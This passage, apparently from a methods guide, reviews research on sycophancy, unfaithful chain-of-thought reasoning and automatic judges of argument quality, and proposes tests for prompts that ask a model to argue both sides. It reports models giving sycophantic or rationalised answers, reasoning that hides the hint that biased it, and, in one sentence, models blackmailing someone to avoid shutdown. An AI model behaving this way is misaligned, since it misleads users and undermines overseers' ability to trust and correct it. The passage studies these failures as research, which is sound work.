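Reasoning helped five of the six models, some of them a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more sycophantic with reasoning, an exception to Feng and colleagues' overall conclusion. The row for o3-mini is hard to interpret because o3-mini is a reasoning model, which writes a hidden chain of thought even when the prompt asks for a bare answer.

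The researchers then read the reasoning behind the sycophantic answers of the three open models. On questions with a right answer, the most common problem was that the reasoning supported another option, or none, but ended on the suggested one. Less often, the model made up a fact or made a calculation error that favoured the suggested option. On questions without a right answer, the reasoning usually listed the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks. The sycophantic answers had much the same length, sentence structure and tone as the others, so a reader would have difficulty recognising them by their style.

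Requiring a section for the other side makes one-sidedness easier to spot. A slanted model could still write a token opposing case, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from either case. Checking whether the conclusion follows is easier for a reader than judging whether a case is as strong as it could be.

### How far this applies to a scaffold

These four studies tested ordinary step-by-step reasoning, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. None asked a model to argue against its own answer. It is reasonable to infer that the same thing happens when a prompt asks for an opposing case. However, such a prompt makes the model write down reasons it would otherwise have left out, and that difference could matter a lot.

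The experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues comes closer, because their models read arguments against answers they had already given. Those models had the opposite problem and often gave up right answers. Picking the most effective argument for each question from a pool written by several models raised the flip rate by up to 23.6 points compared with using the model's own arguments, though some of that increase follows automatically from selecting arguments that worked.

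But those arguments came from outside the session, and the prompt introduced each one as an argument that "supports another choice as correct". A model that has just written an opposing case because a prompt told it to may give that case too little weight. It may also give it far too much, like Llama-3.1-8B in Hu and colleagues' one-reason test, which proposed a new answer every time. A user therefore has to find out which applies to the model and prompt at hand.

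### Evidence that reasoning can change an answer

Feng and colleagues tracked which answer their three open models leaned towards as they reasoned. In some responses, an early leaning towards the suggested answer later reversed. The text of these responses seldom mentioned the suggestion or argued against it, so written reasoning can also fail to show a correction that took place.

The difficulty of the question seems to matter a good deal. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer partway through its chain of thought by using a probe, by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer, and by having another model read the text so far. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods could often predict the final answer from the start, long before it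 was evident from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together, as expected if the model is working the answer out.

The researchers measured how much faster the text-reading method improved than the probe did, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions was less clearly genuine. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost entirely in responses where the probe also showed a large shift. But they didn't consistently happen at the same moment as the shift, so a "wait" in the text doesn't reliably mark when the model changed course.

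Once a model has written down an answer, it rarely changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after the first answer in each chain of thought, using five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of these later passages confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and generally fewer than 2% corrected an error. The later passages made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. In a similar analysis, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checking after an answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all by correcting the formatting.

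Models whose first answers are mostly right have little to correct, which partly explains a low rate of correction. The models found those answers through their earlier reasoning, so that reasoning still mattered. But the low rate suggests that an objection is more likely to affect the outcome if it comes before the model states an answer.

Reasoning can also be partly a rationalisation and still influence the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) hinted at a wrong answer and collected 40 chains of thought that reached it without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening of each one into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more text they pasted, the more often the model reached the wrong answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack,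 and the word "wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the text leads to the answer but doesn't mention the hint that biased the text.

Keeping a settled answer can be sensible. Cox and colleagues point out that if a confident model makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, returning to its original answer may be better than following the mistake to its conclusion. Such reasoning is unfaithful, but the answer is more likely to be right.

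### Editing the opposing case

A user can test a scaffold without seeing any activations. The method is to save the first answer and the opposing case, then run only the reconciliation step in a new session:

> Here are a question, a first answer and a case against that answer. Weigh the two cases and give your conclusion.

The user then changes the case and leaves everything else alone. Running the original version again serves as the control.

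The obvious test is to delete the opposing case and see whether the answer changes, but this is useful only when arguing both sides changed the model's first answer. If the model returns to that answer without the opposing case, the case was probably responsible for the change. If the model never changed its answer, deletion shows very little, since an honest model that rejected a weak objection would also give the same answer without it.

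Deletion also needs some care. Macar and colleagues found that models often wrote a deleted idea back in later, so they resampled until it stayed out. For a sentence *S*, they compared the final answers in runs without its content, *A′*, with the answers in runs that included it, *A*:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A')\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. In a scenario where models blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50%, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 points, so the most dramatic reason in the text had almost no effect. A user can compare the percentages instead of using the formula, but should check that the new reconciliation doesn't bring back the case that was removed.

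A rejected case can also affect the answer. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) deleted failed attempts from chains of thought and found that accuracy improved, because the failed attempts had kept biasing the reasoning after the model backtracked. If deleting the opposing case makes the final answers more accurate, the user should probably leave it out.

One test is to replace the opposing case with filler of about the same length that is unrelated to the question. If the answer still changes, the model is reacting to the request to reconsider, or to the presence of any text in the case's place.

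If the original opposing case was weak, a model that weighs arguments properly would have rejected it, so the user needs to test a stronger one. It is best to have the same model write several cases and choose the strongest. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into chains of thought, handwritten ones had little effect on the outcome, while sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. A clumsy insertion can therefore make a model look less responsive than it is.

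The user can **plant a decisive fact** in the opposing case. The fact should make the first answer untenable, and the model must have no good reason to doubt it. A claim that Mercury's surface reaches 600 °C won't do, because a well-informed model should reject it. In the example about school start times, the opposing case could cite a new Note E, which reports that the schools had miscalculated their marks and that there was no rise. The user should add Note E to the notes in the reconciliation prompt so that the model can check it. The model should then withdraw its claim that marks rose by 4 points.

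The user can **reverse the sides** by keeping both texts but presenting the opposing case as the first answer and the first answer as the case against it. A model that weighs the reasons should usually reach the same conclusion as before. If it switches, it may be defending whichever answer the prompt calls the first. If the model has to write both cases again, the instructions should differ only in the side they assign. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) uses a pair of prompts like this, one for an answer and one against it. Both ask for at most two sentences and allow the same creativity.

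Cutting the response off before the opposing case and forcing an answer is a quicker test, but its results are harder to interpret. *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that an early forced answer can be wrong because the model hasn't finished working, which hides the importance of the steps it has already taken. Changing one step and letting the model continue is a better test.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A tester runs a scaffold on three models and, for each model, picks 100 questions on which it kept its first answer. The tester then edits the opposing case, reruns the reconciliation step and counts how many final answers change.

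| Edit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, run again | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Filler | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Stronger case | 6 | 22 | 7 |
| Decisive fact | 9 | 86 | 12 |
| Sides reversed | 7 | 10 | 81 |

Model A keeps its answer whatever the opposing case contains, even when a planted fact rules that answer out. It also keeps its answer when the prompt presents that answer as the opposing case. This is what we would expect if the model settles the question beforehand and, in the reconciliation step, only describes a weighing that didn't decide the answer. The rise from 4 changed answers to 9 may well be chance. If no question changed in both runs, McNemar's statistic is (9 − 4)²/13, or about 1.9, which is below the usual threshold of 3.84.

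Model B ignores filler, sometimes accepts a stronger case and nearly always accepts a decisive fact. The tester can correct for the changes that happen anyway:

$$\frac{f_{\text{edit}}-f_{\text{rerun}}}{1-f_{\text{rerun}}}=\frac{0.86-0.05}{1-0.05}\approx 0.85$$

The planted fact changed about 85% of the Model B answers that would otherwise have stayed the same, compared with about 5% for Model A. When Model B kept its first answers in the original run, it was probably because the objections were weak.

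Model C looks just like Model A until the tester reverses the sides. It then changes 81 answers, because it favors whatever the prompt presents as the first answer. Giving both cases neutral labels might fix this but would do little for Model A.

A model might also change 40 answers after filler. The tester would then know that it changes its answer whenever the prompt leaves room for an objection, and that its response to a decisive fact is weak evidence about its reasoning.

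The tester needs a separate set of questions for answers that the scaffold did change. Suppose there are 40, and the model returns to its first answer on 3 of them when the original case is run again. If it returns to its first answer on 31 when the case is deleted and on 30 when the case is replaced with filler, the content of the case caused most of the changes. If the figures are 5 and 4, the model would have changed its answer anyway when asked to look again, and a plain request to check the answer would work as well with less text.

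These counts show whether the opposing case affects the answer, not whether it makes the answer more accurate. The 22 changes that Model B made after reading a stronger case could all be harmful, since a strong argument can be misleading. The tester still has to count the helpful and harmful changes separately.

The counts also can't show that the text is faithful in every respect. In the experiment by Macar and colleagues, the reasoning affected the answer, but a hint that it never mentioned had shaped the reasoning. A slanted question could shape both cases in the same way. The tester should therefore repeat the test with the slant removed or, as in SWAY, with the user's stated view reversed.

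### When the provider hides the reasoning

Many reasoning models write a chain of thought that the user can see only as a summary, or not at all. The opposing case in the visible response may be a tidied version of an objection the model considered and rejected earlier, or new text written only because the prompt asked for it. A summary can't show which happened, since it may leave out the passage where the answer changed. Without access to the model's activations, the user can't use probes or steering either.

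Hidden reasoning weakens the deletion test most, because the model may come up with the same objection again before it answers, even after the user removes the opposing case from the visible text. An unchanged answer could then mean that the case had no effect or that the model recreated it. A planted fact is more dependable, provided the model couldn't have known it or worked it out, because the fact can only reach the answer through the text that the user supplied. Filler and reversed sides also still work as tests of the whole system, since they need only the prompt and the final answer. They can show that the opposing case changes the result, but not what the model did with it before answering.

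## Judging whether the argument itself is better

Nobody can mark an answer to "Should a town make its buses free?" as right or wrong, so a tester can't count helpful and harmful flips or calculate a Brier score. The tester can still judge whether the answer gives better reasons, but a text that mentions both sides tends to look better reasoned than one that doesn't, even when the extra sentences add nothing.

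### What makes an argument good

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth et al., 2017) provides a widely used list of 15 criteria for argument quality, drawn from earlier theories of argument. One is overall quality, and the other 14 fall into three groups, each with a summary criterion and several narrower ones.

| Summary dimension | What it asks | Narrower dimensions |
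|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Do the reasons support the conclusion? | Premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient |
| Effectiveness | Does the text persuade its readers? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Reasonableness | Does the text help to settle the issue? | Readers can accept how it argues, it contributes to a resolution, and it meets the objections one would expect |

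A premise is acceptable if a reader has good reason to believe it, and relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. Premises are sufficient if together they are enough to justify the conclusion. In the example about school start times, the 4-point rise in marks was relevant, and acceptable because it came from the notes. But it wasn't sufficient, since similar schools had gained 3 points without changing their hours. An opposing case is most useful for finding where premises are insufficient.

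An argument's persuasiveness is separate from the quality of its reasons. A clear, well-arranged text can persuade people even if its premise is false, and a sound argument can be tedious to read. Someone choosing between two prompts usually wants to know first which one produces better reasons.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) labels the paragraphs of essays, and its labels include counterclaim, rebuttal and concession. A counterclaim states an opposing position, a rebuttal defeats or undercuts that position, and a concession acknowledges that an opposing concern has force. Asking a model to argue both sides guarantees at most that its answer will contain a counterclaim.

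An objection counts as answered if the text gives a reason to think it false, irrelevant or outweighed, or changes the conclusion to allow for it. "Critics worry about the cost, but the benefits are considerable" mentions an objection without answering it, because it doesn't compare the cost with anything. "The scheme would cost more than it saves, so the town should try it on one route first" answers the objection by accepting it and recommending a smaller trial.

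*How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (O'Keefe, 1999) combined the results of many experiments that compared how well one-sided and two-sided messages persuaded people. On average, two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages if they refuted the opposing arguments, and less persuasive if they mentioned those arguments without refuting them. Both differences were small, and advertisements followed a somewhat different pattern.

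O'Keefe's meta-analysis suggests that adding a paragraph of objections with no reply can make a text seem weaker to readers. But it concerns persuasion, and a misleading refutation may persuade people as well as a sound one. A writer who wants to inform people may have to leave an objection unanswered because there is no good answer to it. That is honest if the writer also narrows the conclusion or states it less confidently.

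### How many different arguments models have

A tester who asks a model for objections, and then asks the same model whether its answer deals with them, won't learn which objections the model missed. Kim and colleagues give some idea of how many there might be. They collected 1,039 essays by people from 195 debates in the *New York Times*, which had invited several writers to respond to each question. The median essay was 352 words long. Versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax then wrote 16,661 essays on the same questions.

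The models wrote under three conditions. In the first, they got only the question. In the second, they had to write a set of essays that varied as much as possible in position, claims and supporting arguments. In the third, they got a sketch of one human writer's main argument, background and tone.

Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments in a debate substantially overlapped. To compare groups of different sizes, Kim and colleagues calculated how many arguments would have no match in a sample of *m*. If an argument overlaps with *d* of the others in a group of *n*, the chance that a sample containing it includes none of those *d* is

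$$\binom{n-1-d}{m-1}\bigg/\binom{n-1}{m-1}$$

The average of these chances over the whole group is the expected share of unique arguments.

Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument and we sample five of the nine. When one of the two is in the sample, the chance that the other isn't among the remaining four is 35/70, or 50%, so each of the two counts as half unique.

By this measure, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments when they got only the question. The 3.4% figure covers one representative argument from each of the five models, not all 16,661 essays. Although the models came from five different companies, they nearly always shared their main argument with at least one other model. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five said that people should keep up essential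 hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same.

The gap was also large in 61 *Boston Review* forums, where the essays are about three times as long. In those forums, 78.6% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models'.

Asking for variety raised the share of unique arguments within a single model's set to between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini). But many of the new arguments had no counterpart in the human essays, and each model recovered only about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini. All five models together recovered 73.9%. They found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, for example, one of the four human writers proposed raising entrance fees, but no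 model made that its main argument.

The models' supporting points were also similar to one another. In 16 debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking for variety raised the models' figure to 22.9%, and giving a single model sketches of different human writers raised it to 18.4%. The models' points also tended to be more general. On cybersecurity, one human writer recommended complex passwords and frequent software patches, while MiniMax wrote that security failures "create significant externalities".

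### What this means for an opposing case

Kim and colleagues did not test prompts that ask a model to argue against its own answer, so their results apply to such prompts only indirectly. Most likely, the opposing case will be the one most models would give. This may be very helpful to a user who has never thought about the question, but a user who already knows the standard objections will learn less, and a second model from another company may well repeat the same objections.

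In a study closer to the situation in a scaffold, Kim and colleagues measured how often essays on opposite sides of 26 two-sided debates used overlapping supporting points. The overlap was 12.7% of points for models and 6.5% for people. In a debate about doping in sport, one model essay supported legalisation because drug tests favour rich countries that can afford to hide doping. Another opposed it because rich countries can afford better drugs. Both points are reasonable, and sharing an observation is not a fault, but an opposing case that reuses the first case's material gives the reader fewer new considerations than its length suggests.

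The models also arranged their essays differently from human writers. The table gives the percentage of paragraphs of one kind that came directly before a paragraph of another kind, for human writers and for models given only the question. A proposal is a paragraph that recommends a course of action.

| Paragraph and the next one | People, NYT | Models, NYT | People, *Boston Review* | Models, *Boston Review* |
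|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal, then proposal | 18.2 | 36.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| Concession, then proposal | 14.6 | 28.5 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| Rebuttal, then more rebuttal | 21.2 | 10.9 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Concession, then support | 47.1 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 22.8 |

In the short essays, models went straight from a rebuttal or concession to a recommendation about twice as often as people did, and they continued a rebuttal into the next paragraph about half as often. They often seem to have dealt with the objection only briefly before concluding. But in the longer essays, models were only slightly more likely than people to go straight to a recommendation, and they extended their rebuttals more often than people did. A one-paragraph rebuttal can also be good, so these figures show how the models tended to arrange their arguments, not how well they answered objections.

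The study measured the variety of arguments rather than their overall quality. An argument that only one person made may be rare because it is weak. The newspaper had also chosen writers with different backgrounds, which is a demanding standard for a model given only a question. Even so, a simple precaution when checking whether a text deals with the important objections is to get some of them from people who hold the other view, or from their writing.

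### How well models write and judge arguments

Counterargument benchmarks are a limited measure of whether a model's objections are good. *ArgBench* has 46 tasks, and in two of them a model reads an argument and writes a counterargument. BertScore then measures how similar in meaning the result is to a reference counterargument. A close paraphrase of a weak reference will therefore score well, and a good reply can score badly if it attacks a premise the reference ignored.

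DeepSeek-R1-7B averaged 0.789 on the ten writing tasks with a plain prompt and 0.814 with a chain of thought. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.820 with a plain prompt. These averages include tasks such as summarising an argument, and they don't measure whether the counterarguments refuted anything.

In the same benchmark, the models had more trouble with tasks that assess the quality of arguments, such as choosing the better of two arguments or rating one as low, medium or high. These tasks are scored by F<sub>1</sub>, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds. A perfect score is 1, and the two DeepSeek models scored between 0.37 and 0.40 with these prompts. F<sub>1</sub> isn't comparable with the earlier scores, but 0.4 is too low to trust a single verdict. Stronger models have appeared since, so the figures are best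 read as a reason to test a judge before relying on it.

Models can do better on longer texts. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people as judges of 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and older automated systems produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of the topic.

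The larger models often ranked the speeches much as people did, and some agreed with individual human raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. But the stronger models gave lower scores than people did, particularly to the automated speeches. Qwen-72B and the human raters both gave speeches by experts an average score of about 4. For speeches by GPT-2, a much older language model, Qwen-72B's average was about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. This is a good reason to have a model compare two texts on the same question instead of scoring each one separately.

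Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches of about 600 words. All five strong judges, one from each model family, rated them above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether human listeners would agree. The experts' speeches were transcribed from recordings, which probably put them at a disadvantage next to polished prose. When Llama-3.3-70B explained its scores, it described GPT-4.1's speeches as clear and coherent more often than those from any other source.

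An opening speech is also one-sided. A judge that can recognise a good one may still miss whether a text answers an objection.

### What automatic judges reward

If a judge rewards balanced wording, a two-sided prompt can raise a response's score without improving any of its reasons. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined which attributes are associated with preferred responses in 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. For each pair, 21 models judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes. The table shows how often the response with more of an attribute was the one the dataset marked as better.

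| Attribute | Response with more of it was marked as better (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 78.8 |
| Confidence | 65.2 |
| Qualification | 64.6 |
| Acknowledged limitations | 58.5 |
| Uncertainty | 55.7 |
| Hedging | 54.3 |

The datasets' labels came from people, AI models and benchmarks, so they are not the judges' own preferences. They suggest that better responses fairly often qualify their claims, while hedging has little association with quality. Confidence is linked to better responses as strongly as qualification is, which makes sense if people like clear claims with definite limits. These results don't show that qualification caused the preference, because careful writers may also make fewer mistakes.

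Cao and colleagues separately estimated how much each attribute influenced the judges' own choices, where 1 is the average influence. Acknowledged limitations scored 1.04, qualification 0.64 and hedging 0.57, while a correct final answer scored 3.94. These figures measure the strength of the influence but not its direction, so a judge that disliked hedging could have the same score as one that liked it.

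More worryingly, judges agree more often about form than about substance. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed 92.9% of the time about which one acknowledged more limitations. They agreed only 66.0% of the time about which had the more correct final answer, and 64.2% about which was more factually accurate. These percentages exclude comparisons where a judge gave no clear verdict or changed it when the responses swapped places. Scores for whether a text acknowledges the other side will therefore be consistent, and a tester could easily mistake that consistency for evidence that the scores matter.

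Kim and colleagues compared human and model essays more directly. They gave several automatic evaluators 550 pairs of essays with equivalent main arguments. One evaluator, a model that rated each essay from 1 to 3 on Wachsmuth's 15 dimensions and averaged the ratings, favoured the model-written essays in 96.2% of debates. When it was given only the main arguments, it favoured the model-written ones in 62.7%, so most of its preference must have come from the rest of the essay. The model-written essays could have had better supporting reasons, smoother writing, or both. Two evaluators trained on human preferences favoured the model-written essays in every debate, while one trained on preferences in creative writing did not clearly favour either side's essays.

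All six evaluators also tended to favour essays whose main argument appeared in other essays in the same group. With the human essays, they favoured the common arguments in 59% to 75% of debates, though the lowest figure was not statistically significant. These arguments may be common because they are good, but an evaluator with this tendency could mark down an unusual objection, which may be the most useful thing an opposing case can offer.

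Averaging makes it easy for form to hide a fault in substance. Suppose a rewrite improves a text's clarity, arrangement, style and apparent credibility by one point each. Its average over the 15 dimensions rises by

$$\frac{4\times 1}{15}\approx 0.27$$

Suppose the rewrite also introduces a false premise, so the ratings for acceptable premises and for cogency both fall from 3 to 1. This lowers the average by (2 + 2)/15, also about 0.27, so the score hasn't changed, although the argument now depends on something false. If the judge doesn't notice the false premise, the score goes up.

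To check how much a judge rewards balanced wording, a tester can take a finished text and add a sentence that contains no objection or answer, such as "Critics raise important concerns, and reasonable people disagree." If this raises the score by 0.3, and a two-sided prompt raises it by 0.4, most of the prompt's apparent benefit could come from wording alone.

### False balance

Some questions have two sides only because the prompt requires them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) lists "false balance toward absent parties" as a form of sycophancy, in which a model hedges on a correct claim, or treats unequal positions as equal, to avoid seeming dismissive of people who aren't in the conversation. A prompt that requires an opposing case can have the same effect even if no such people exist.

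In their example of hedging on a settled question, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The bad reply mentions various theories and describes the science as "complex and still debated". Each phrase sounds moderate, but the reply gives a false picture of the evidence. The good reply says the scientific consensus strongly rejects a link and that the journal retracted the original study for fraud. It deals with the case for a link more fully than the bad reply does, because it explains why that case fails.

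Bhattacharjee and colleagues classify the bad reply as implicit agreement because the user had assumed that vaccines cause autism. If the user had asked neutrally whether there was a link, the same reply would have been a clear case of false balance.

Their labels for claims can help a tester decide how much balance a question deserves. A claim is "contested" if there is evidence on both sides and experts genuinely disagree. It is "invalid" if the evidence refutes it, and "unsupported" if it could have evidence behind it but doesn't. A separate label covers religious and value-based claims, which evidence alone can't settle. For a contested question, a good answer explains what the disagreement depends on. For a settled one, it gives the answer first and then says why the main objection fails. The prompt can ask for this:

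> If the evidence settles the question, say so in the first sentence. Mention the opposing view only to explain what is wrong with it.

The tester should label each question as settled or open before reading any answers, since a fluent opposing case can make a settled question look open. A model that doesn't know whether the evidence settles a question should say so rather than present both sides as equally strong, just as a model unsure of a date should lower its confidence rather than offer a compromise between two dates.

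Some evaluations reward acknowledgement on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes an evaluation that uses pairs of prompts on the same political topic, written from opposing viewpoints. It scores whether the model is equally helpful to both, whether it acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether it refuses to answer. Acknowledgement is reasonable on a contested political topic, but a caveat is enough to earn some credit for it, and applying the same criterion to the vaccine question would give the bad reply a higher score. The comparison between the two prompts is more useful for testing a scaffold, because it will show if a model gives one side three specific reasons and the other two vague ones, even if it treats both politely.

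### A scoring procedure

The following procedure compares a two-sided prompt with a plain one. It needs a set of questions, a few raters and some people who disagree with the likely conclusions.

1. **List the objections first.** Ask people who hold the opposing view for their three to five strongest reasons, or take them from something those people have written. Don't ask the model under test.
2. **Label each question** as settled, contested or a matter of values.
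3. **Ask both prompts for a final text of the same length.** Score only that text, and remove headings such as "opposing case" that reveal which prompt produced it. If the lengths differ by more than about 10%, ask again.
4. **Check the facts before anyone rates the texts.** Mark claims that are false and claims that nobody can trace to a source. A text whose conclusion depends on a false claim loses on that question.
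5. **Count the objections.** For each one on the list, record whether the text mentions it and whether it answers it.
6. **Ask holders of the opposing view** whether the text states their main reason as they would state it. They don't have to agree with the conclusion.
7. **Show raters both texts in random order** without saying where they came from. Ask whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, then how persuasive each text is, and only then which they prefer. Keep these scores separate.

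The final texts should be equal in length because extra length could otherwise explain the gain, as in the tests of accuracy. This may seem unfair to the two-sided prompt, which has more to discuss, but the model can still write at any length before the final text.

A model can be one of the raters if it did not write the texts. The tester should show it each pair in both orders and count a preference that changes with the order as a tie.

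Each question then gives one overall preference, which the tester can treat as a coin toss, as in McNemar's test. With 30 questions and no ties, one prompt has to win at least 21 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A score of 18 to 12 would be encouraging but weak evidence that the winning prompt is better.

### Two passages, scored

In an invented example, a town is deciding whether to make its buses free, and the tester has labelled the question as contested. Supporters have given three reasons: some people can't afford the fare, free travel would take cars off the road, and boarding would be faster if nobody had to pay. Both passages reach the same conclusion.

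Passage A:

> Whether buses should be free is a complex question, with strong arguments on both sides. Supporters rightly point out that free travel could help people on low incomes, take cars off the road and speed up boarding. These are important points that deserve serious consideration. However, free buses also cost money, and what works in one town may not work in another. On balance, the town should keep fares for now, while remaining open to options that reflect the needs of all residents.

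Passage B:

> The town should keep bus fares. They bring in £2 million a year, which pays for every evening service. The best reason to make buses free is that some people can't afford them, but free passes for people on low incomes would solve that problem for £300,000. Free travel would also do little to reduce traffic. When the town made one route free for three months, only 1 new trip in 10 replaced a car journey, and most of the others replaced walking.

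Suppose the town's records confirm the figures in passage B. Six supporters of free buses read both passages, and a rater scores each passage from 1 to 3 on two questions.

| Measure | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 83 | 85 |
| Objections mentioned | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Objections answered | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Supporters who recognise their main reason | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Acknowledges opposing views (1–3) | 3 | 2 |
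| Reasons are sufficient for the conclusion (1–3) | 1 | 2 |

Passage A has the better form but answers none of the objections. It mentions them all courteously, so a judge looking for acknowledgement would prefer it. But its only reasons for keeping fares are that free buses cost money and that towns differ, and both would apply equally well to almost any proposal. You could change "keep fares" to "make buses free" and hardly edit the rest.

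Passage B has the better argument. It concedes that some people can't afford the fare and proposes a cheaper remedy, and it answers the point about traffic with a trial result. It leaves out boarding times, so it wouldn't get full marks, and a three-month trial on one route is limited evidence.

The supporters' responses don't separate the passages well, because people can recognise their view in a bare list of reasons. Their comments are more useful than the count. Suppose the two who were unhappy with passage B say that many people entitled to free passes never apply for them. If that is true, "would solve that problem" is too strong, and the tester should add a fourth objection to the list for the next version. Passage B would then answer two of the four objections, and passage A would still answer none.
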